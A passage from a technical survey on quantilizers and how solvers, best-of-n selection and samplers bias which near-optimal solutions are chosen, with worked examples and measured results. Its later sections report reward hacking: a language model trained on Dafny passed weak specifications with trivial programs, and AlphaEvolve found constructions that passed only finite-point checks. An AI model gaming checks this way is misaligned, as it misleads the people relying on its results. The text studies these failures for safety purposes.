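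InferenceTimePessimism had the higher average in eight of the twelve combinations of task and reward model for Phi-3-Mini, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured it, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for each case but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n. They suspect that the tasks hid its advantage, because each answer was either right or wrong. In that case, average-case and uniform coverage are equal and best-of-n should do well. In their test of how accuracy changes with n, the program also used best-of-n when it accepted no answer. This fallback keeps the ratio at or below n, but the tighter cap from β no longer applies to every answer.

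Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, ran similar tests with up to 1,024 answers and also found that best-of-n eventually gets worse. InferenceTimePessimism avoided this but stopped improving early. They argue that aggressive selection is worth the risk for prompts where high rewards are rare, but caution is better where many answers score near the maximum. Their method estimates which case applies from the top few rewards and adjusts the selection accordingly. It reached higher true rewards than InferenceTimePessimism and did not get worse later. However, they note that the estimate can be unreliable with fewer than 50 answers.

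The early plateau may be weak evidence about the original algorithm. Hsu and colleagues write its rule without subtracting the threshold λ, so each answer's weight is proportional to its reward. In that form, if the average reward is 0.5, no answer can become more than twice as likely as under the base. Because the method can barely move away from the base, it will stop improving early.

Another way to limit selection is to tune its strength. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which too much selection inevitably lowers true performance, and introduces HedgeTune, a procedure for finding the best setting. In the paper's experiments, HedgeTune clearly outperformed standard best-of-n with little extra computation. The paper also introduces Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of answers and returns the best. By the same reasoning as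 for best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson's density ratio is at most the average number of draws.

### The 2026 case for best-of-n

Sriraman and Block question whether expected reward is the right way to judge best-of-n. (Block also co-wrote the 2025 paper.) People usually compare two answers instead of scoring each one numerically, and developers train reward models on such comparisons. Sriraman and Block therefore use the win rate, the chance that the chosen answer beats a fresh draw from the base. They measure the reward model's error by m, the rate at which it misjudges comparisons between two base answers.

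Ignoring logarithms, best-of-n's regret is at most n × m plus the amount of the good policy's probability that exceeds n times the base's. No algorithm that chooses among base draws can guarantee much lower regret, so best-of-n is nearly optimal if the designer picks the right n. The n × m term comes from the same two-line proof as the harm bound, with misjudged comparisons as the cost.

Too many draws still cause reward hacking. To remedy this, Sriraman and Block penalize a policy wherever its probability exceeds M times the base's. They prove that the best policy under this penalty redraws from the top 1/M of the base. This is exactly a quantilizer with q = 1/M, although they don't cite Taylor's work. To implement it, they pick uniformly from the best n/M of n draws, rounded up, and their regret bound doesn't get worse as n grows.

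In the airline example, if the flawed schedule has the top score, best-of-n returns it 0.1% of the time with 1,000 draws, 1% with 10,000 and 63% with a million. A uniform pick from the best thousandth of the draws returns it 0.1% of the time in all three cases.

Sriraman and Block also prove that InferenceTimePessimism's target distribution can have a far higher win-rate regret than the quantilizer. Their construction has three types of answer. In one instance, ordinary answers make up 98% of the base and have a predicted reward of 0, while good answers make up 1.99% and have a predicted reward of 0.25. The other 0.01% are traps, which have a predicted reward of 1 but are the worst answers of all. A quantilizer with q = 0.02 ignores differences in predicted reward within its top 2%, so it returns a trap 0.5% of the time. InferenceTimePessimism gives traps extra weight for their higher predicted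 reward, so it returns one at least 2% of the time unless it also returns ordinary answers. To get down to 0.5%, it would have to return an ordinary answer nearly three quarters of the time.

Sriraman and Block report no experiments, so it remains an open question whether the quantilizer beats a well-tuned best-of-n in practice. They expect best-of-n to remain the standard method wherever the possible drop in performance as n grows doesn't matter.

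Win rate is also a poor measure of hidden harm, because a lost comparison counts the same whether the chosen answer is slightly dull or catastrophic. Sriraman and Block prove that, if rewards have no ceiling, any algorithm's expected reward can fall arbitrarily far short of the good policy's, even when the reward model almost never misjudges a comparison. The n/k limit on the density ratio doesn't depend on how performance is measured, so expected harm is still at most n/k times the base's.

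## How do solvers favour some near-optimal solutions over others?

Developers design solvers to find one good solution quickly, and the shortcuts that save time also determine which of several equally good solutions the solver returns. The resulting bias can be slight or total. *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of total bias that is small enough to trace by hand. The example is an integer program, a problem with a linear objective, linear constraints and whole-number variables.

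A school has three free places and five applicants: Ann, Bob, Cat and a pair of twins who will only come together. The school wants to fill as many places as possible. There are four ways to fill all three: the twins with Ann, the twins with Bob, the twins with Cat, or Ann, Bob and Cat together. Including those that leave places empty, there are 12 feasible choices. With a uniform base over these 12 and q = 1/3, the exact quantilizer picks each of the four full choices with probability 1/4, a density ratio of 3.

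With default settings, the commercial solvers Gurobi 9.1.1 and CPLEX 12.9 always admit the trio, whatever order the variables are entered in. The trio's probability is therefore four times what it is under the exact quantilizer, and its density ratio is 12. Demeulemeester and colleagues see no clear reason why the twins should always lose. Newer versions may behave differently on this example, but IBM, which makes CPLEX, confirms that the solver doesn't look for alternative optimal solutions by default.

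### Default values and branching order

A typical SAT solver picks a variable, tries a value, works out what follows, and backtracks if it reaches a contradiction. Suppose a solver has to fill all three places and starts with the twins, trying "no" before "yes". Rejecting the twins forces it to admit everyone else, so it returns the trio. If it tries "yes" first, it admits the twins and then Ann. If it starts with Ann and tries "no" first, it has to admit the twins, then rejects Bob and admits Cat. Each of these settings gives one solution a probability of 1.

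Some shortcuts fix a variable's value without branching. Ermon, Gomes and Selman (2012), in *Uniform Solution Sampling Using a Constraint Solver As an Oracle*, mention the pure-literal rule: if a variable appears in a formula only without negation, the solver can set it to true. The rule never makes a solvable problem unsolvable, but it excludes every solution in which that variable is false. For example, the formula "x₁ or x₂" has three solutions. A solver that applies the rule to both variables always sets both to true, so that solution is three times as likely as under a uniform draw.

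Ermon and colleagues point out that choosing the variable order and the values to try at random still doesn't make sampling uniform, even for "x₁ or x₂". The solution with both variables true has a probability of 1/4, and the other two have 3/8 each.

In the school problem, random branching favours the trio. If the solver considers the twins first, which happens a quarter of the time, a coin toss rejects them half the time and the trio follows. If it considers another child first, all four solutions turn out to be equally likely. The trio's probability is therefore

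1/4 × 1/2 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 5/16

or 1.25 times the exact quantilizer's. The coin gives "yes" and "no" equal chances, although accepting the twins leads to three solutions and rejecting them to only one. A fair choice would accept the twins with probability 3/4. Finding that number means counting solutions, which is what the exact samplers described earlier do and what makes them slow.

A bias of 1.25 compounds when a plan has many separate parts. If a city solves 20 independent copies of the school problem with random branching, the plan that admits the trio everywhere is 1.25^20, or about 87 times, as likely as it should be. With 100 copies, the factor is about five billion.

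### Searching near earlier solutions

A program can find several solutions by adding a constraint that forbids each one it finds, then continuing the search. If the solver considers the twins first, then Ann, Bob and Cat, and always tries "no" before "yes", it finds the trio first, then the twins with Cat, the twins with Bob, and the twins with Ann. If it stops after two solutions and the school picks one of them at random, the trio and the twins with Cat each have a probability of 1/2, twice what uniform sampling would give, and the other two solutions can't be picked.

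Stopping the search early skews which solutions are found, and the effect is much worse on larger problems. Consecutive solutions tend to share the decisions near the top of the search tree, because the solver revises its most recent decisions first. Seven yes-or-no decisions allow 128 combinations, so a list of 100 schedules may differ only in the last seven decisions out of thousands.

Some fast samplers search for new solutions near old ones. *Efficient Sampling of SAT and SMT Solutions for Testing and Verification* (Dutra, 2019) describes QuickSampler, which starts with a random assignment that may break the constraints and finds a solution close to it. It then flips each variable in turn, finds the nearest solution with that change, and combines several such changes to produce new candidates. This needs few solver calls, so QuickSampler can generate millions of candidates quickly.

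The first step alone is biased. The school problem has 16 possible assignments, and the trio is the nearest solution to five of them, so its probability is again 5/16. The other three solutions split the remaining 11 equally if the program breaks ties at random. The trio is nearest to more assignments because it is relatively far from the other solutions.

Searching in small steps has the opposite effect. Any two solutions that include the twins differ in two decisions, but both differ from the trio in three. A search that starts from one of them and changes at most two decisions at a time can never reach the trio. If it starts from the trio, it can never leave. One method can therefore sample an isolated solution too often while another never finds it.

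Carrasco, Cadar and Donaldson, in *Scalable SMT Sampling for Floating-Point Formulas via Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, describe the related SMTSampler, which handles constraints on numbers as well as true-or-false variables. It also starts from random target values, because the solver is deterministic and could otherwise produce samples that are too similar. They state that SMTSampler's output isn't uniform.

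### Relaxation, rounding and simplification

Integer-programming solvers usually begin by letting variables take fractional values. The school could then admit half of the twins' application, which would take up one place. This relaxed problem is much easier to solve, and the standard methods return a corner of its set of optimal answers. In the school problem, that set has seven corners. Four are solutions to the original problem, and in the other three the school half-admits the twins and fully admits two of the other children.

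Rounding can then favour particular solutions. If a solver rounds the half down to "no" and fills the free place, it gets the trio from all three fractional corners. If it is equally likely to start from any of the seven corners, it returns the trio with probability 4/7, or 2.3 times the exact quantilizer's. (This is one way a solver could come to prefer the trio, and may not be why Gurobi and CPLEX do.)

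Solvers favour corners more strongly when variables can take many values. Suppose a planner has to divide ten identical power plants among wind, solar and gas, and all 66 possible divisions cost the same. A program that gives each technology a random weight and maximizes the weighted total will always choose ten plants of one kind. The three single-technology plans then have an average probability of 1/3, which is 22 times the 1/66 they would have under uniform sampling, and the 63 mixed plans never appear.

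Solvers also simplify a problem before searching. Ann, Bob and Cat have the same effect on the score, so a solver may add a rule that they must be admitted in alphabetical order. The only solutions left are then the twins with Ann, and the trio. Even a perfectly uniform sampler would return each with probability 1/2. Demeulemeester and colleagues warn about such symmetry-breaking rules and about dominance rules, which discard solutions when the solver can prove that others at least as good remain.

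The table collects the results for the school problem.

| Method | Probability of the trio | Largest P/Q | Largest P/γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quantilizer | 0.25 | 1 | 3 |
| Random order and values | 0.31 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| First two solutions found, then a random pick | 0.50 | 2 | 6 |
| Uniform draw after symmetry breaking | 0.50 | 2 | 6 |
| Rounding from a random corner | 0.57 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Gurobi and CPLEX defaults, as tested | 1 | 4 | 12 |

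Even a lottery designed to be fair may not be uniform over solutions. Demeulemeester and colleagues suggest picking the trio 40% of the time and each of the other three solutions 20% of the time, which gives every child a 60% chance of a place. A uniform draw would admit the twins 75% of the time and the other children 50% of the time. The largest P/Q for the fairer lottery is 1.6.

### What the Gurobi and CPLEX solution pools promise

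Both solvers can store several solutions in a pool. Gurobi's *Solution Pool* documentation describes three search modes:

- Mode 0, the default, looks for one optimal solution and keeps others that it happens to find on the way. Which ones it finds depends on the exact path of the search, and different settings can produce a different set.
- Mode 1 puts extra effort into finding more solutions, but not systematically and with no guarantee of their quality. Simplifications may already have removed some solutions, provided that at least one optimal solution remains.
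- Mode 2 searches the entire feasible space for the n best solutions.

Mode 2 has the most useful guarantee for a quantilizer. If the base is uniform over N feasible solutions, a random pick from the complete list of the k best is an exact quantilizer with q = k/N, under Carey's convention that allows any order among ties. However, this q may be much smaller than the designer intended. Suppose the school accepts any choice that fills at least two places. Eight choices qualify, so each should have probability 1/8. If the school asks for only four solutions, mode 2 returns the four that fill all three places, and a random pick gives each of them probability 1/4. Gurobi lists solutions from best to worst, so a program that always takes the first one is a maximizer.

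The promise holds only if the user sets the optimality gap to zero, since otherwise the solver may stop while slightly better solutions are missing from the list. A user who started in mode 0 or 1 also has to reset the model before switching to mode 2, because the solver can't recover solutions it has already removed. If the problem has continuous variables, such as exact departure times, Gurobi generally treats solutions with the same whole-number values as equivalent and keeps only one of them. It could therefore keep a schedule with harmless departure times and drop one with harmful times, or the reverse.

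If the solver runs out of time, Gurobi reports a limit on how good any undiscovered solution could be. In one of its examples, which minimizes cost, that limit is 200 and the fourth and fifth solutions cost 180 and 220. The first four are therefore certain to be the four best, but an undiscovered solution could be better than the fifth. A designer could pick at random from the first four and still know the result is a quantilizer with q = 4/N.

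CPLEX fills its solution pool using its "populate" procedure. According to the *Solution Pool* documentation for AIMMS, modelling software that uses CPLEX, the procedure first solves the problem and then continues exploring the same search tree. IBM's *solution pool intensity* page lists four levels of effort. IBM describes the lower three only as producing fewer or more solutions, and expects level 2 to produce enough for most purposes. Only level 4 is meant to list all solutions, and IBM warns that this can take a lot of time and memory even for small models.

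The procedure also stops after 20 solutions by default, according to IBM's *maximum number of solutions generated for solution pool by populate* page. If the airline has 1,000 near-optimal schedules and picks at random from 20 of them, each of those 20 is 50 times as likely to be chosen as under the exact quantilizer. For listing all optimal solutions, IBM recommends a pool gap of zero, level 4 and a limit of 2.1 billion.

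Even the rule for replacing solutions in a full pool can change which solutions remain. By default, CPLEX replaces the oldest solution with the newest, according to IBM's *solution pool replacement strategy* page. Suppose the pool holds two solutions and a solver finds the four school solutions in the order given earlier, starting with the trio. The default rule would leave the twins with Bob and the twins with Ann in the pool, whereas stopping after two solutions would leave the trio and the twins with Cat.

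CPLEX can also replace solutions to keep the pool diverse. In the school problem, the most diverse pair always includes the trio, because the trio differs most from the other solutions. A random pick from that pair returns the trio half the time, twice as often as uniform sampling would. A diverse pool helps a person compare options, but picking from it at random oversamples unusual solutions.

### Why a new random seed doesn't give a known distribution

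A random seed typically changes how a solver breaks ties and which parts of the search tree it explores first. A solution's probability is then the fraction of seeds for which the search ends at that solution. In the school problem, following every path gives a probability of 5/16. This is infeasible for a real timetable, and each run of the solver returns only the solution at the end of one path.

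Some solutions may also be unreachable with any seed. If a simplification has removed a schedule, randomness in the later search cannot bring it back. Where one route through the search dominates, changing the details may not produce different solutions, just as reordering the variables made no difference in Demeulemeester and colleagues' example.

Varied output can also hide a strong preference for some solutions. Suppose an airline runs its solver with 100 seeds and gets 100 different schedules. The solver might still have a 1% chance of returning a particular one of them. If there are a billion near-optimal schedules, that is ten million times the exact quantilizer's probability.

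### Measured bias in quantum annealers

Some of the most detailed measurements come from quantum annealers. These machines represent yes-or-no variables as quantum "spins", each pointing up or down, and gradually steer them towards a low-energy arrangement. The energy corresponds to the objective, so the lowest-energy arrangements, called ground states, are the optimal solutions. Physicists call it fair sampling when a machine returns all ground states equally often.

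Measuring how fairly a solver samples optimal solutions requires knowing all of them. In *Optimization versus fair sampling in quantum annealing*, Hitomi and Ohzeki (2026) used rings of spins for which they could derive the full set mathematically. They ran problems with up to 162 variables on a D-Wave Advantage machine, taking 3,000 samples per setting. They compared the results with simulated annealing, a non-quantum algorithm that makes random changes and gradually accepts fewer of those that worsen the solution.

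The 162-variable problem has two optimal solutions, which are mirror images. Among the runs that reached an optimum, D-Wave's machine returned one solution 91.9% of the time and the other 8.1%. The favoured solution was therefore 1.84 times as likely as it would be under uniform sampling, where the maximum ratio is 2. Simulated annealing returned the two solutions almost equally often, but it reached an optimum in only 15% of its runs, compared with 50% for D-Wave's machine.

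These results are for two larger solution sets. The last column gives the calculated distance that a perfectly uniform sampler would typically show by chance with the same number of optimal samples.

| Problem and method | Optimal solutions | Runs that reached one | Total variation distance from uniform | Distance expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 variables, D-Wave | 166 | 39% | 0.300 | 0.15 |
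| 160 variables, D-Wave | 160 | 87% | 0.317 | 0.10 |
| 160 variables, simulated annealing | 160 | 52% | 0.136 | 0.13 |

The annealer's bias is clearly larger than chance would explain, while simulated annealing on the 160-variable problem looks close to uniform. On the 83-variable problem, the annealer sampled unevenly even though it found 164 of the 166 optimal solutions. With 166 solutions, a total variation distance of 0.300 from uniform means the most favoured solution could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 51 times as likely as it would be under uniform sampling.

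Better optimization did not reduce the bias either. Pausing partway through each run raised the success rate at 83 variables from 42% to 86%, but the distance from uniform also rose, from 0.231 to 0.308. When Hitomi and Ohzeki grouped each solution with its mirror image, the distance barely changed. They can't say how much of the bias comes from the physics of annealing and how much from hardware imperfections or the way they mapped the problem onto the chip.

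Theory suggests that some bias would remain on perfect hardware. Maruyama and Ohzeki (2026), in *Interpretation of Unfair Sampling in Quantum Annealing by Node Centrality*, build a network by linking optimal solutions that the annealer can easily move between, and relate each solution's probability to how central it is in the network. *Uniformity Bias in Ground-State Sampling Induced by Replica Alignment* (2025) describes a simple case in which the solutions form a chain, each one flip away from the next, and the annealer favours those in the middle.

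In the simplest version of the theory, a solution's probability is the square of its centrality score. For a chain of five solutions, this gives probabilities of 1/12, 1/4, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/12, so the middle solution is 1.67 times as likely as it would be under uniform sampling. In a longer chain, the ends become extremely unlikely, but the middle never reaches twice its uniform probability.

The older literature often focuses on missing solutions. *Exponentially-Biased Ground-State Sampling of Quantum Annealing Machines with Transverse-Field Driving Hamiltonians* (2016) examined a D-Wave 2X machine because earlier work suggested that annealers make some solutions exponentially unlikely. *Uncertain fate of fair sampling in quantum annealing* (2018) distinguishes "hard suppression", where a solution's probability is zero, from "soft suppression", where it is merely too low. Only excess probability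 weakens the harm bound, so suppression does serious damage when it shifts the probability onto a few remaining solutions. If only ten of a billion solutions remain, the harm factor becomes at least 100 million times larger.

Annealing can still favour some solutions over others when constraints are added to the process. *Ground-State Sampling Correspondence between Penalty-Based and Constrained Quantum Annealing* (2026) simulated one method that penalizes infeasible solutions and another that excludes them. Larger penalties made the first method sample more uniformly, but both methods were still biased after long runs, and the bias grew with problem size.

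### Measured bias in configuration samplers

Testers of configurable software want a uniform sample of the valid combinations of options that users can switch on or off. Ermon and colleagues developed the sampler STS to avoid the bias of ordinary SAT solvers, but it was among the samplers that failed uniformity tests by Zeyen and colleagues.

STS extends partial solutions a few variables at a time. At each stage it keeps up to k of them at random and lists all their valid extensions. If k is at least the total number of solutions, the result is exactly uniform. But in the school problem, with k = 1 and one variable per stage, the sampler keeps "twins admitted" or "twins rejected" with equal probability. It therefore returns the trio half the time, twice as often as it would under uniform sampling.

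Ermon and colleagues prove that the error in a single stage is small if k is large. When each stage adds one variable and k = 100, no partial solution is more than 1% likelier than another. But the theorem assumes that the partial solutions entering the stage are uniform, which usually stops being true after the first few stages.

We can't convert Zeyen and colleagues' results into density ratios, because a statistical test shows only whether a sampler departs from uniform, not which solution it favours most. Measuring every solution's frequency is feasible only for small problems. Their most direct test needs at least five samples per solution, or about 131,000 samples for JHipster, a web development tool with 45 options and 26,256 valid configurations. Many formulas that testers use have more than 2^64 solutions.

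### Measured bias in energy planning

Energy planners often look for alternatives to the cheapest plan, because cost models leave out political and social factors. *ORACLE* (Turan, Moret and Bardow, 2025) compared methods for generating such alternatives on a model of Switzerland's energy system in 2050. It considered six technologies, including solar, wind, nuclear and gas, and allowed each method up to 200 runs.

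Each of the five existing methods repeatedly optimizes a weighted sum of the technologies' capacities while keeping the total cost within a set margin of the minimum. The methods differ mainly in how they choose the weights. Optimizing a weighted sum produces designs at the edges of the near-optimal region, as in the example with ten power plants, so mixed designs from the middle are likely to be missing.

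Turan and colleagues measured how far the near-optimal region might extend beyond the designs found so far and mixtures of them. This distance started at about 40 gigawatts (GW) for a single technology. Their method, ORACLE, chooses each run to reduce the distance, and brought it below 1 GW in 30 runs. None of the other methods did so in 200 runs. Three that use random or systematic weights reduced it to about 4.5 GW. Their designs enclosed nearly as much of the region as ORACLE's did, so part of the remaining distance comes from weaker proof of where the region ends.

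Even those methods left large gaps between the designs they returned. One of them, which first maximizes and minimizes each technology in turn, found nothing close to a design with moderate amounts of solar, wind and gas. The closest design it returned had a lot of wind and no solar. A planner who looked only at the returned designs might wrongly conclude that the moderate mix was too expensive.

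The oldest method, Hop-Skip-Jump, did worst. It chooses new weights to discourage technologies that earlier designs used, so each run depends on the previous ones. The distance hardly fell, and the method missed designs that combine high levels of solar, wind and gas.

It makes more sense to compare a method with uniform sampling by region than by individual design, because the data don't give a density ratio for each design. With continuous capacities, a uniform distribution gives any exact design a probability of zero, so a random pick from a fixed list has an infinite ratio. If all of a method's designs lie within a tenth of the near-optimal region, a random pick from them lands in that tenth ten times as often as a uniform draw would. Turan and colleagues found that the volume enclosed by Hop-Skip-Jump's designs was too small to show on the same chart as the other methods' volumes, so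 its ratio must be much higher than ten if those volumes are close to the volume of the whole near-optimal region.

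## When does the bias favour solutions that exploit gaps in the model?

The damage from a solver's bias depends on whether it over-selects schedules with high hidden costs. The covariance between density ratio and hidden cost measures this exactly, whereas the largest density ratio only limits the damage the bias could do. For example, a solver can return one harmless near-optimal schedule hundreds of times too often without doing extra harm.

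### The covariance identity

Let w(a) = P(a)/Q(a) be the weight of solution a, which is how many times as often the working system selects it as the exact quantilizer would. Suppose the system returns only solutions that Q can return. The average weight under Q is then Σ Q(a) w(a) = Σ P(a) = 1, and the expected cost is

E_P[c] = Σ P(a) c(a) = Σ Q(a) w(a) c(a) = E_Q[w × c]

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Since the average weight is 1,

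E_P[c] = E_Q[c] + Cov_Q(w, c)

The covariance is positive if the over-selected solutions tend to be the harmful ones, zero if weight and cost are unrelated, and negative if the system tends to avoid harm. (If the system sometimes returns solutions from outside the near-optimal set, the identity covers only the other draws, and the designer has to average in the cost of the outsiders.)

The same algebra connects Q to the base:

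E_P[c] = E_γ[c] + Cov_γ(Q/γ, c) + Cov_Q(P/Q, c)

The first covariance comes from preferring high scores at all, so it is present even with an exact quantilizer. The second comes from the sampler's bias.

In the airline example, 1,000 of a million schedules are near-optimal, and one of those 1,000 causes harm C, which is $10 million. If the solver returns one particular near-optimal schedule half the time, the largest P/Q is 500 and the largest density ratio is 500,000, regardless of which schedule it is.

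| Direction of the bias | Probability of the flawed schedule | Covariance | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to cost: the favourite is harmless, and the flawed schedule keeps its proper share | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001C, or $10,000 |
| Towards the exploit: the favourite is the flawed schedule | 0.5 | 0.499C | 0.5C, or $5 million |
| Away from the exploit: the favourite is harmless, and the flawed schedule appears a tenth as often as it should | 0.0001 | −0.0009C | 0.0001C, or $1,000 |

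The bound from the largest ratio is $5 million in all three cases, but only the second reaches it.

A favourable bias can save at most $10,000, the exact quantilizer's whole expected cost, while an unfavourable one can add as much as $9.99 million. A designer should therefore prefer an exact sampler unless the chance of the second case is below about 0.2%, even if they think the third case is by far the most likely.

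Nobody can calculate the covariance in advance, because c is unknown. The designer has to judge its likely sign from how the solver works and how similar systems have behaved.

### The optimizer's curse

A search that favours high scores also favours overestimates. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits this observation, the "optimizer's curse", to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. Suppose two schedules save the same amount, and the estimate for each is equally likely to be $10,000 too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high three times out of four, and by $5,000 on average, although neither estimate is biased. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the general result from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages.

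Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, call the amount by which a predictor overestimates its top-ranked candidate a "selection tax". If the predictor's errors average zero and have light tails, with a typical size of σ, the top-ranked of N candidates is overestimated by at most 2σ√(ln N) on average. They also construct cases in which the overestimate grows at this rate.

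An exact quantilizer also tends to choose schedules whose scores are too high. Suppose all million feasible schedules are equally good, and their scores differ only by normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $10,000. The top schedule's score is then about $49,000 too high on average, while the best 1,000 scores are about $34,000 too high on average. Most of the overestimate therefore comes from selecting high scores at all, and always taking the top schedule adds only about $15,000.

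Rare, large errors are far more dangerous. Ma and Zhao show that if a predictor seriously overrates a fraction p of candidates, the chance that the top pick among N is one of them can reach roughly N × p, capped at 1. If one schedule in a million is flawed, a solver that searches all million and takes the best may return it every time. An exact quantilizer with q = 0.001 returns it at most 0.1% of the time, because it chooses uniformly from the top 1,000 schedules. A solver that lists the best schedules first and stops early favours the highest-ranked ones, so it can return the flawed schedule more often than that.

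The curse applies only to harm that raises the score. Exhausting schedules can qualify, since a schedule can be cheap because it gives crews little usable rest. If the harm came from a crew hotel with a faulty fire alarm, and that hotel cost the same as the others, a preference for high scores would give no reason to expect a positive covariance. Ties also weaken the effect. If the score is the number of crews and all 1,000 schedules need the same number, the solver's choice among them depends on something other than the score.

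A model's average accuracy is not enough to tell whether it will lead to good choices. Ma and Zhao prove that two predictors can have identical mean squared errors while one leads to the best candidate and the other to the worst. They also fitted 432 predictors on three design tasks for which they knew every true answer. In one setting, the rank correlation between the usual accuracy measure (R²) and the quality of the resulting choices was only 0.33.

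### Tight constraints and sparse data

Solvers tend to return solutions at the limits of the constraints, because going up to a limit usually saves money. If a limit in the model is slightly wrong, the solution may violate the real limit.

In *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this on models of a methane reactor, a chemical plant and Hanoi's water network. In each, a program had learned one constraint, such as the minimum water pressure at every junction, from simulations. They added a standard safety margin, large enough to cover the learned constraint's error on about 90% of random inputs, and then optimized many objectives.

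The margin hardly helped. The returned decisions broke the true constraint 49%, 37% and 51% of the time on the three problems without the margin, and 49%, 35% and 49% of the time with it.

In a further experiment on the reactor and the plant, Thind and colleagues tested whether the margin was simply weak near the boundary. They compared the returned decisions with random inputs equally close to the boundary. In almost every run, the margin covered a smaller share of the returned decisions than of the random inputs, by 12 to 70 percentage points, so the optimizer was finding places where the learned constraint was too lenient. In the worst run, the margin covered only 17% of the returned decisions, and errors too large for it were roughly eight times as common among them as among the random inputs.

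When Thind and colleagues added a strong penalty that pulled the optimizer towards a point well inside the learned limits, coverage reached 100% in 28 of 30 runs. A solver's bias can therefore protect against model error if it pulls solutions away from those limits.

The direction of the bias can depend on a minor detail of the objective, as an example from the same paper shows. A decision has two parts, u and v, each between 0 and 1. The true constraint is u + v ≤ 1, but the learned constraint ignores u and requires only v ≤ 1. With a margin of 0.9, this becomes v ≤ 0.1. The margin covers 90% of random points, missing only those with u above 0.9. Every objective in the example rewards a high v, so the solver always sets v to 0.1. If the objective also slightly rewards a low u, the solver returns u = 0, which is safe. If it slightly rewards a high u, the solver returns u = 1, and the total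 of 1.1 breaks the true constraint.

Engineers report the same pattern in other fields. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) notes that an optimizer tends to select designs that are rare or absent in the training data, because prediction errors there make the designs look better than they are. *HFORD* (2026), on radio chip components, describes an "optimization illusion" in which a learned model predicts that the optimized design meets its target almost perfectly, but a full electromagnetic simulation shows that it misses by a wide margin. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) identifies the mismatch between training data and near-optimal designs as the main source of error in optimization from a fixed dataset.

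This matters especially for a quantilizer whose base distribution γ is past human behaviour. If the designer fits the model to records of that behaviour, the model will usually be least reliable where γ is smallest. A solver that moves into such a region raises both the density ratio and the likely hidden cost.

These studies compare an optimizer with random inputs, so they measure the two covariances combined and don't isolate the sampler's bias. An exact quantilizer would also select high-scoring designs, so it would share some of the error. A direct test would compare the solver's choices with uniform draws from the same near-optimal set.

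### Loopholes in formal specifications

Some gaps are in the written requirements, and a solver may find them, even without machine learning, because they offer the easiest way to succeed. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) discusses programs that build a controller from a logical specification of the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the system meets these guarantees". The specification is true whenever the assumptions are false, so a controller can satisfy it by forcing the environment to break them. For example, a controller that must prevent a tank from overflowing, provided that the drain stays clear, could meet its specification by blocking the drain.

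In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a language model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks code against a formal specification. The model's verified reward on held-out problems rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Tan inspected the answers to five problems and found that part of the gain came from weak specifications. One specification required only that the result be at least zero, and the model wrote a program that returned zero. Another included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model's program called it.

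Tan filtered out weak, leaky and trivial tasks, leaving 1,149 of 2,334. In a similar training run on the filtered tasks, the reward peaked at 24.7%. The drop doesn't show how much of the original gain came from exploitation, because the filter also made the tasks harder and they came from a wider range of sources.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to evolve programs, which was tested on 67 mathematical problems. For some problems, a condition had to hold everywhere, such as a function being positive, but the checking program tested only a finite set of points. AlphaEvolve could then find constructions that passed at those points but were not genuine solutions.

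Easy exploits can be heavily overrepresented in the output. Suppose 5% of a collection of open mathematical conjectures contain a mistake in their formal statement, and an automated prover settles the flawed ones ten times as often as the correct ones. About 34% of the conjectures it settles will then be flawed. In the terms above, the flawed statements have a weight of nearly 7.

Something similar happens in practice with automated theorem provers. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements written for the proof checker Lean. Provers regularly try to prove or disprove the statements, and when the maintainers inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, they mostly find mistakes in the statements. Contributors have found and fixed 291 such mistakes, including those found by other methods.

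The training data can contain the same weakness. *ExVerus* (2026) found that many tasks in one set of verified programs had conditions that were true by definition, which made the programs trivial to verify. After filtering, 67 tasks remained.

Other evidence points to a smaller effect. *OEIS Open* (2026) predicts that flawed conjectures will be easier to resolve, but it also reports that the prover AlphaProof Nexus resolved 44 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences, and that human reviewers checked all 44 statements and found no mistakes. If the reviewers missed nothing, the share of flawed statements among conjectures resolved this way is probably below 7%. *Formal Conjectures* reports that another prover, Aristotle, solved a problem by Paul Erdős without using an assumption that someone had included by accident. In the calculation above, the flawed statements lose their advantage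 as the prover gets better at proving the correct ones.

Weak specifications can also come from a lack of skill. *Re:Form* (2025) examined 115 failures by a small language model that had to write specifications as well as code. In 60 cases the specification was too weak, but only four were trivial, and *Re:Form* concludes that trivial cheating was rare. Weak specifications still leave gaps for a later solver to exploit, even if the model that wrote them wasn't searching for loopholes.

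The bias also depends on how the designer scores cheating. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with a reward that ranks a program with an altered specification below an honest but unfinished proof. This discourages known kinds of cheating, but it can't remove a gap that was in the original specification.

### Bias that has nothing to do with harm

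Much solver bias comes from variable order, default values and tie-breaking, which may be unrelated to hidden cost. Suppose an airline's solver always returns the same one of the 1,000 near-optimal schedules, for reasons unrelated to pilots' rest. As far as the designer knows, this schedule has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the flawed one. The expected cost is therefore $10,000, the same as for the exact quantilizer, even though the solver's largest P/Q is 1,000.

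The risk is more concentrated with the solver. If the airline faces the same timetable for 12 months, an exact quantilizer has about a 1.2% chance of using the flawed schedule at least once, while the solver has a 0.1% chance of using it in all 12 months. The expected number of bad months is the same, but the solver's bad case is much worse, and worse still if harm builds up when the same pilots lose sleep each month.

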